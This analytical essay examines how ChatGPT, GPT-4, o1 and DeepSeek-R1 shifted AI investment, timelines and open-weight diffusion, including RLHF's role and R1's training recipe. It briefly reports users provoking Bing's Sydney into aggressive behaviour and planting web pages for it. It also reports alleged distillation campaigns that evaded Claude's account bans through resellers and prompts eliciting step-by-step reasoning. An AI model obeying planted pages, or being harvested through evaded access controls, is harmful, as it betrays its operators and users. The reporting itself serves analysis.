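The journalist Karen Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged the company to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them into declaring a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It later merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group built the Gemini models.

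Microsoft, already OpenAI's main backer, announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, and in February it added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. According to Hao, Meta also turned its full resources to generative AI after ChatGPT's release, and Chinese companies and investors began seriously funding very large models only once they had evidence that they could recover the cost.

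All these companies already knew that large language models worked. In the earlier inequality for funding a project, $pV > C$, GPT-3 had raised $p$, the chance of success, and ChatGPT then raised $V$, the value of succeeding. As an invented example, suppose a company can spend $500 million for an 80% chance of building a good model. If the model would be worth $400 million, the project loses money on average, but if it would be worth $4 billion, the project makes a large profit on average.

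Relying on the order of events still slightly overstates ChatGPT's influence. Microsoft announced its investment less than eight weeks after the launch, and companies rarely negotiate a deal that large from scratch in that time. An analyst would need to know what Microsoft and OpenAI had discussed by November before attributing the investment to ChatGPT.

### The exchange between Christiano and Habryka

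The best-known attempt to quantify these effects is an argument in a comment thread on the forum LessWrong. Paul Christiano led much of OpenAI's early work on training models with human feedback and left the company at the start of 2021. His post *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) defended that work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments.

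Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano called this implausible and asked how much total investment there would be in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to startups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft.

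On those figures, $10 billion is 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and said he could probably agree to an increase of that size. He guessed that it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, 1 to 2 weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He estimated that the release's total effect, including effects besides investment, was 1 to 4 weeks. He said he hadn't thought about it much.

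Habryka thought this money would be aimed at AGI more directly than most AI spending, so he assumed each dollar would have 3 to 5 times the usual effect. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. With these adjustments, his estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

His multiplier accounts for only part of the disagreement. Applied to Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks, it gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of the disagreement has to come from the unlikely but severe case. Neither of them explained how to convert a percentage of investment into a number of weeks, which is the step readers most need explained.

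### How much investment there was

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, paid an average salary of $300,000, and spent twice as much on capital as on pay, each would employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total workforce of roughly 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the four companies' combined investment was closer to $50 billion. Someone else pointed out that the larger total is easier to defend if it includes spending on chips and chip companies.

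If the $10 billion stays fixed, a smaller total makes ChatGPT look more important, at 20% of $50 billion. But Habryka had given two arguments for the $10 billion, and only the first is independent of the total. He compared ChatGPT with other products worth about $10 billion that had similar numbers of users. He also treated the $10 billion as a share of how much AI investment varies from year to year, in which case a smaller total would shrink the $10 billion too and leave the percentage about the same. When the UBS estimate came out, Habryka also raised his view of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would make the figure $15 billion.

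The choice of total overlaps with his multiplier. Habryka had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much to speed up AGI as a dollar spent on AGI research. If a share $a$ of all AI investment is aimed at AGI, and all the extra money is, then

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{1}{a + 0.1(1 - a)}$$

This gives a multiplier of 5 when $a$ is 11% and 3 when $a$ is 26%, so his range is consistent with his earlier guess. If only half of the extra money were aimed at AGI, the same shares would give a multiplier of about 1.6 to 2.8. A total that counts only spending on frontier models already includes this correction, so applying the multiplier to it would make the correction twice.

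### From money to weeks

If AI progress were proportional to spending, a 2% to 5% rise in spending lasting one year would add 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. In practice, progress rises less than proportionally, because the extra researchers are less experienced and chips take time to arrive. If progress rises only with the square root of spending, the gain is about half as large. This roughly fits Christiano's guess of less than a week for a one-year rise.

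A lasting rise is worth more. If spending grows by a factor $g$ each year and a release lifts it permanently by a fraction $x$, every later level of spending arrives earlier by

$$\text{date shift in weeks} = 52 \times \frac{\ln(1 + x)}{\ln g}$$

The table applies these assumptions to three sizes of increase. The 20% row uses the commenter's lower total. The growth rates are illustrative.

| Rise in investment | One year, proportional returns | One year, square-root returns | Lasting, spending doubles yearly | Lasting, spending grows 50% a year |
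|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 5% | 2.6 weeks | 1.3 weeks | 3.7 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| 20% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |

Without Habryka's multiplier, several of these assumptions reach 8 weeks with the lower investment total, but none do with his own. The lasting columns also assume that the date depends only on spending. That is generous, because even a lab with unlimited money can't train a model before the chips exist.

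Early money may also compound, as the gain from Chinchilla could, but the 2023 discussion did not settle how strongly.

### Would GPT-4 have had the same effect?

Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such a large effect because people had badly underestimated what language models could do. He thought they would have realized this eventually, probably by the time GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT moved forward and by how long.

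OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have triggered the same surge, ChatGPT added 2% to 5% to investment for only those 15 weeks. With proportional returns, that would have brought AGI forward by two to five days. A 20% rise would have brought it forward by 3 weeks. On this assumption the rediscovery delay is also about 15 weeks, so the upper end of Habryka's range would require the release to have brought AGI forward by slightly more than the whole delay. His estimate therefore makes much more sense if GPT-4 would not have triggered the same surge by itself, or if ChatGPT had a lasting effect on the race.

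Brockman's account supports Christiano on this point. He told Stratechery that OpenAI's staff knew from their first conversations with GPT-4 that it would change the world, but he was surprised that people loved GPT-3.5. Other products, including AI image generators, were also attracting investors, and Christiano noted that language-model startups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations.

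GPT-3 is the best evidence on the other side. Customers had been able to use it since 2020, but the public paid it little attention, so selling a capable model doesn't necessarily make people aware of what it can do. OpenAI had more data than anyone about how people used its models and still misjudged the demand for ChatGPT. If it had released GPT-4 only through the API, the public might have taken much longer to notice.

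Karnofsky described two ways investment might respond. ChatGPT might have generated so much excitement that money and talent poured in as fast as possible, in which case an earlier launch would make that investment start earlier. Or investment might follow the best abilities visible to the public, in which case it would depend mainly on GPT-4 and ChatGPT's launch date would hardly matter. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. He also expected most of the progress in those months to come from companies that were already well funded and working at nearly full speed.

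I find Christiano's argument more convincing, mainly because OpenAI was preparing to serve GPT-4 to a large audience. A chat product based on GPT-4 would have been an obvious idea, and it would have been hard to ignore. Fifteen weeks may still be too short, because without the lessons of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI would have had to fix its login system and other problems in the spring.

The effects of ChatGPT and GPT-4 are hard to separate in later data. Annual figures for venture funding, hiring or published papers in 2023 combine them, and most of the year came after both launches. Share prices move daily, so an economist can compare companies with high and low exposure to language models. But OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and investors learned how popular it was over several weeks, so the price change on any one day reflects only part of the news. Share prices also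 reflect expected profits, which can rise without AI arriving any sooner. The most useful records would be companies' internal spending plans from early November 2022 and from early March 2023, just before GPT-4. Hao's reporting suggests that Google's plans changed a great deal, but it doesn't give a dollar amount.

### Whether the causes add up to too much

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would account for a far larger increase in AI investment than there was to explain. ChatGPT was one of many influences, along with OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, the design of the Transformer and Microsoft's willingness to pay. If each is credited with $10 billion or more, the sum soon exceeds any plausible change in total investment.

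In response, Habryka guessed that annual AI investment varies by perhaps 50% and that about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That half amounts to $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of it. He thought that share was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano then found a flaw in his own objection. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and variance is the square of the typical size of an effect:

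$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots + \sigma_n^2$$

A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each, up or down, produce a typical swing of only $100 billion, because many cancel out. The same correction applies to Habryka's budget. If the total is $200 billion and the typical swing is half that, the variance is 10,000, in billions of dollars squared. Products account for half of this, or 5,000, and a $10 billion effect contributes 100, or 2% of the products' share. For a $500 billion total, the figure is about 0.3%. Habryka's claim was therefore more modest than he made it sound, and the objection does not rule it out.

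The causes were not independent, though. ChatGPT could not have existed without GPT-3.5, and OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-3.5 without Microsoft's money. The launch would not have happened without any one of these causes, so adding up separate estimates of their effects would count it more than once.

### Did research on human feedback make ChatGPT possible?

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's preferences. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano and colleagues published the method in June 2017, demonstrating it on video games and simulated robots. A team at OpenAI under Geoffrey Irving completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others at the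 company later used the method to build products.

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact because he thought it was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved significantly. He thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. In the direct comparisons he had seen, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning.

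Those comparisons used ordinary requests, but Habryka cared more about what happened when users tried to make a chatbot misbehave. Offensive output had embarrassed companies before. Soon after ChatGPT's launch, the blog Astral Codex Ten described how a company trains its chatbot never to say anything offensive and journalists try to trick the chatbot into saying something racist. RLHF did not end this pattern, but it may have made ChatGPT safe enough for a company to keep online.

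Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, in February 2023 was an accidental test of how much RLHF matters to a commercial product. Users soon got Sydney to behave aggressively, and some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka thought that if they were right, Sydney showed the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another commenter blamed poor training in general, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find. The episode is weak evidence for either side because Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several ways and Microsoft's training method was unconfirmed.

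Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about whether someone else would have done the work. Christiano said that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help. Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also describes Schulman as having led ChatGPT's creation. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman cared about safety too and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

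Habryka's best evidence was that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system by then except Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which strengthens his case. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but that was also partly the work of someone from OpenAI, because Irving had moved to DeepMind.

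That evidence weakens the case against publishing. The 2017 paper was available to everyone for more than five years before ChatGPT, and rivals made little use of it. They probably lacked a reason to build the system, or people who had done it before. If another group would have invented RLHF at any time in those five years, the paper's publication had little effect on when a chatbot like ChatGPT could appear. Habryka's argument is stronger against doing the research inside a company that was also training the best language models than against publishing it. Christiano partly agreed, since he found the case against safety researchers helping to train language models more persuasive than the case against RLHF.

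He guessed, wildly by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures agree, because 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. Even if the work brought forward a public awakening like the one after ChatGPT by a week, he did not consider this a major harm, because so few people were working on AI risk in 2018 that losing a week mattered little.

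One commenter replied that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the research had no net effect, good or bad. Christiano answered that developing it earlier still matters. By the same reasoning, the benefit to safety research is the value of having RLHF sooner, which Christiano admitted was less than he had hoped. The more advanced safety methods he wanted to build on it began to work only with models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have studied other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF.

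### A separate guess about Anthropic

A commenter gave a larger estimate in a different discussion in 2023. While arguing with Karnofsky about whether a careful AI company does more good than harm, the commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had shortened the time to transformative AI by 3 to 5 months. The commenter based this mostly on the belief that OpenAI had launched both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because it had a competitor.

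| What is removed | Outcome | Guess | Whose guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release of ChatGPT | Arrival of AGI | 1 to 4 weeks | Christiano |
| The release of ChatGPT | Arrival of AGI | 8 to 16 weeks | Habryka |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Arrival of powerful AI | A few days | Christiano |
| Anthropic's existence | Arrival of transformative AI, inferred mostly from earlier product launches | 3 to 5 months | A commenter |

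The Anthropic figure covers everything the company did over nine months, including launching products with features that OpenAI then had to match. It also assumes that releasing a product some months earlier brings transformative AI forward by the same number of months, which Karnofsky called a big leap. The commenter replied that the months would compound, through investment and AI that helps to build AI, so 3 to 5 months was if anything too low. Karnofsky did not see how, since the events in question would almost certainly happen before transformative AI anyway, and having them three months earlier should bring it forward by three months at most.

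The evidence that Anthropic hurried OpenAI is also weak. Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 and chose not to release it, so any pressure came from what OpenAI believed its rival might do. OpenAI also spent about six months between finishing GPT-4 and launching it, which would be surprising if it were racing to release its best model. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said that if the company dropped out of the race, its rivals would be delighted because their chances of winning would improve. He has an obvious interest in that view, but it still suggests that removing one competitor might not slow the others much.

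### Public concern and regulation

ChatGPT also made far more people worry about AI, which could slow development. Karnofsky argued that a later launch would have delayed policymakers' attention, so for anyone who hopes regulation will help, getting that attention earlier offsets some of the acceleration. He suspected that politicians respond to excitement itself more than researchers do. If so, ChatGPT may have brought regulation forward more than it did the technology.

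Governments did react. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT, and that November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. Some of this would have happened without ChatGPT. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training set the limit at GPT-4, not ChatGPT, and was published about a week after GPT-4 came out. If GPT-4 would have caused the same alarm, ChatGPT also brought the regulatory response forward by around 15 weeks, which is short compared with the years it takes to pass laws.

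Habryka, by contrast, expected regulation to face much stronger opposition now that Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow but smaller competitors can't, so Google and Microsoft might support restrictions that slowed everyone. Karnofsky likewise pointed out that large firms have often backed regulation that slows their own industries.

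Christiano has a more general reason to discount the harm. If developers hold back a useful product, people go on underestimating AI, spending stays low, and the eventual correction is more abrupt. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers could not scale up the more expensive systems as suddenly. He also expects most effective safety work to happen once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. He thinks these effects cancel most of the benefit of slower progress. Someone who expects regulators or safety researchers to use the extra weeks well should discount the harm less than he does.

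## Case study: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and open-weight models

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are both *reasoning models*, language models that work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and kept the training method and the weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights and a paper on its training method. Comparing the two releases helps separate the effect of knowing that reasoning training works from the effect of having the method and the weights, but only partly, because everyone who read the R1 paper already knew about o1.

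### What OpenAI revealed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, attributed the model's ability to reinforcement learning on its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with more compute for this training and with more compute for each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 9% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

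The charts may have been more useful to a rival laboratory than the scores, because a steady rise in performance with compute is a reason to fund a large project, while one good result could come from a trick that soon stops helping. OpenAI also published o1-preview's reasoning on several sample problems, which showed outsiders what kind of output to aim for.

OpenAI did not describe the algorithm or problems it used to train o1, or how it scored the model's attempts. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. OpenAI's reasons for hiding the rest included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the wish to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop others from training models on o1's reasoning.

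### What the R1 paper disclosed

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek's own V3-Base, a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. They first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions to imitate. In each training step, the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored each answer 1 or 0 by comparing mathematical answers with the known solution or running code against tests. The model also received a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right format.

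The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 have the right format, the mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The usual alternative to GRPO needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict rewards.

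R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers R1, explains that DeepSeek added rewards from neural networks only at the end because fixed rules are safer while the reasoning is still fragile. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

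Guo and colleagues gave the learning rates, the batch sizes and the number of training questions of each type. They also reported what failed. Scoring each intermediate step and using a search method borrowed from Go-playing programs both gave little benefit for the computation required. Their early attempts on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful gain on the AIME. Such negative results can save a reader weeks of experiments, but these should be interpreted carefully, because the same paper describes a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from Alibaba that did improve.

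DeepSeek released code for running R1 but not for training it, and the paper has a row of x's in place of a web address for the promised training data. DeepSeek has also expanded the paper since January 2025. The current text compares R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, so an analyst should check which details were public on R1's release date before attributing later developments to them.

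The reported training cost is also easy to misread, because it excludes the base model and earlier experiments. Guo and colleagues put the reasoning training at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek trained the base model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens ($D$), and the model uses 37 billion weights per token ($N$), so the approximation $C \approx 6ND$ gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Epoch AI estimates $4 \times 10^{24}$ for all of R1, which would put over four-fifths of the compute in the base model. The recipe was cheap to follow for a developer that already had a strong base model, but nearly useless to one that had no base model and lacked the means to run DeepSeek's.

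### Which systems followed

| Date | System | What earlier releases could have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-preview | |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | o1: proof that the approach works, scores and sample working |
| December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | The same |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | The same. The two appeared too close together for either to draw on the other's paper |
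| February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o1. R1 came about a month earlier, probably too late to shape the main design |
| March 2025 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | o1, and possibly R1's recipe or outputs |
| April 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen3 | o1, and enough time to use most of what DeepSeek published |

At least five other developers had reasoning models within six months of o1, although OpenAI had not disclosed its method to them. The fastest may have been Anthropic, which had its own version working about two weeks after the announcement, according to hearsay reported by Epoch AI. If so, Anthropic already had nearly everything it needed, and its public release five months later is poor evidence of when it caught up.

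The dates don't show that o1 caused all of this. DeepSeek may have started before o1's release, since it had published GRPO in early 2024 and the press was writing about a secret OpenAI reasoning project by July. But it could also have started after September and still finished by January, because the final runs for R1-Zero and R1 took about 280 hours in total, or 12 days. DeepSeek also had to wait for V3-Base, which it released in December, so the base model may have affected R1's release date more than anything OpenAI announced.

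One experiment bears on whether DeepSeek needed o1. Guo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have put o1's output on the web. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9%. The method therefore works on a model that has never seen text from a reasoning model. The paper doesn't make clear whether they ran the experiment before o1's release or only chose a base model from before it, though dated experiment logs would settle this. If they ran it before, DeepSeek was already working on the same approach, and o1 sped up that work by much less than the four months between the releases suggest.

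Use of R1 is easier to demonstrate because DeepSeek published material whose use can be traced. The paper names three follow-up projects. One of them, Open R1, by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, set out to reproduce the training code and data that DeepSeek had not released. A later model's use of GRPO is weaker evidence, since its developer could have learned the algorithm from DeepSeek's 2024 paper.

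### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek also showed how easily R1's ability transfers to other models. In a form of distillation, it fine-tuned open models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 samples it had prepared for R1, most of them worked solutions that its own model had generated. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
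|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The last row is the most informative. DeepSeek gave the 32-billion-weight Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's output, and it scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the version distilled from R1. For a group with a mid-sized model, R1's answers were much more useful than its training method.

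Using them also took little compute. Two or three passes through 4.3 billion tokens with a model of 32 billion weights take about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. That excludes the compute Alibaba used to train the base model and DeepSeek used to generate the samples.

Distillation transfers a narrower range of abilities than the mathematics scores suggest. The smallest distilled model beat GPT-4o on the AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored 33.8% on the science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%. Small models can store fewer facts, and DeepSeek's training samples were mostly mathematics and code.

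Epoch AI states in a note that this distillation used R1's full probabilities for every possible next token, which only someone with the weights could obtain. But the R1 paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text. This difference matters because any customer can collect the text a model generates, although OpenAI had removed the most valuable part of o1's.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

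In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using compute more efficiently. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. A laboratory with less compute could make its own discoveries, replicate those of the leaders, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models.

A shortage of compute does push developers towards methods that use less of it, such as GRPO. But testing new algorithms at scale takes compute, and richer laboratories can outbid others for researchers. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer laboratories to innovate faster, and points out that OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, invented reasoning models.

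Replication helps both sides, so it does little to change the ratio between them. In one economics study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by other firms working on similar technology increased a firm's market value by 2% to 3%. This measure is a poor match for compute, but the effect is far too small to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since the leader has no stronger rival to learn from. How much compute it saves depends on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation from R1 reduced the initial training compute needed for the Qwen models several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems. Savings across a wide range of tasks are smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of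 the tokens, though other improvements probably explain part of that. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If it saved a hypothetical factor of three, the follower would still have to make up a factor of about 3.3.

This judgement rests on scattered cases measured in different units, as Epoch AI itself says. It is probably too generous about broad ability, because distilled models tend to do best on the benchmarks their developers had in mind. Laboratories that use distillation also still need to do their own reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, argues that models typically have to learn by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

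### Why a model behind an interface still spreads capability

Even under structured access, every answer a customer receives is a potential training example. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said the laboratories had used resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced each account Anthropic banned.

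According to Business Standard's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, MiniMax of data copying, distillation attacks*, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which is a way to get reasoning text even when a developer hides the model's own reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* adds that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude grade answers, which can supply rewards for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If so, outputs from a model released through an interface began to reach a competitor's training data by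 the next day.

A second accusation followed in June, when Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, about a third of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen. MiniMax's come to 130 billion and Alibaba's to 290 billion. Those two amounts could make a serious difference to a model's later training, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of the text they trained on or what it improved.

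The accused companies have said very little in public. CNN asked DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot for comment, but its article *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from any of them. Liu also notes that DeepSeek had not publicly addressed a similar accusation that OpenAI made that month in a memo to a US congressional committee. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian does not speak for any of the four companies, and his argument doesn't address the fake accounts.

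Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, noting that developers commonly distil their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) therefore treats the dispute as part of a longer debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs, and the company has an interest in how people read it because it has long supported limits on chip exports to China. It cited the campaigns as proof that those limits work, arguing that Chinese laboratories depend on American models and need advanced chips to copy them at scale.

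Some of a model's output reaches competitors without any fake accounts. Guo and colleagues say that they added no synthetic data to V3-Base's training text, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models that users had posted. Outsiders have tried to trace such borrowing by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI mentions that the results could mean DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's, but is unsure how much weight to give this interpretation.

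### How far open-weight models lag behind

Epoch AI also measures how long the best open-weight model takes to match the best closed one on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It put the lag at about three months for the period to October 2025. Since January 2026 Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

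The lag varies by task. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. A comparison listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of about 7 months on a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built pieces. Distillation works best on popular mathematics and code benchmarks, so an index that relies on them may understate the lag.

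A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving:

$$\text{lag} \approx \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points the frontier gains per month}}$$

A gap of 8 points and a lag of 4 months imply that the frontier gains about 2 points a month. If it gained only 1 point a month, the same gap would be a lag of 8 months. The timing of a few releases could explain the increase in the lag from 3 months to 4, so the increase is weak evidence that open developers are falling behind.

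None of these figures measures the effect of a particular release. The four-month lag reflects everything that helps followers, including their own research, published papers, distillation and new chips. Estimating a release's effect requires an estimate of how long the lag would have been without it. Suppose, hypothetically, that open models would have trailed by six months if DeepSeek had kept R1 private. Releasing it then shortened the lag by two months, but the same four-month lag could also occur if R1 had made no difference.

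A release that speeds up leaders and followers equally does not change the lag between them, even if its effect is large. The lag can also change when no developer's ability has changed. If Alibaba stops publishing the weights of its best model, open models appear to fall behind, and if OpenAI holds back a finished model for six months, they appear to catch up. The lag between o1 and R1 also depends on which o1 release is used as the starting date. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, but only 34 days after the December version of o1 that it roughly matched.

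### How R1 changed other developers' release policies

Epoch AI reports that after R1's success, several Chinese laboratories followed DeepSeek's example and published their own weights. The clearest case is Baidu, which abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 in 2025 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. This is an example of Bostrom's template hazard, though anyone who favours open models would consider it a benefit. An estimate of R1's effects should include some of the effects of publishing ERNIE 4.5's weights, reduced by the chance that Baidu would have published them anyway. Epoch AI was unsure whether Baidu returned to closed weights with ERNIE 5.0, which would make R1's influence on Baidu temporary.

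Alibaba, by contrast, has become less open. Most of its models have open weights, but it has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, and Epoch AI saw signs in 2026 of a further shift towards closed releases. R1 therefore did not cause Alibaba's openness or keep it from declining.

Meta had been the best-known Western advocate of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an essay that open weights protect privacy, let more people check a model for safety problems and let outside developers improve it. Epoch AI cites reports that, less than two years later, Meta had discussed dropping its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one, and planned to keep the weights of its next generation private at first. By April 2026 it was saying it would eventually offer open versions. These reversals suggest that a company's commercial position affects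 its policy more than a rival's example does, at least after the first year.

### Did R1 speed up the frontier?

The leading developers had little to learn from R1's basic method. A month before R1 appeared, OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, which had a much higher AIME score. Google had a reasoning model on the market, and Anthropic may have had one running since September. R1's details could still have spared these companies some experiments, but developers rarely disclose what they adopt from others, so there is no public evidence that this happened and no good way to rule it out.

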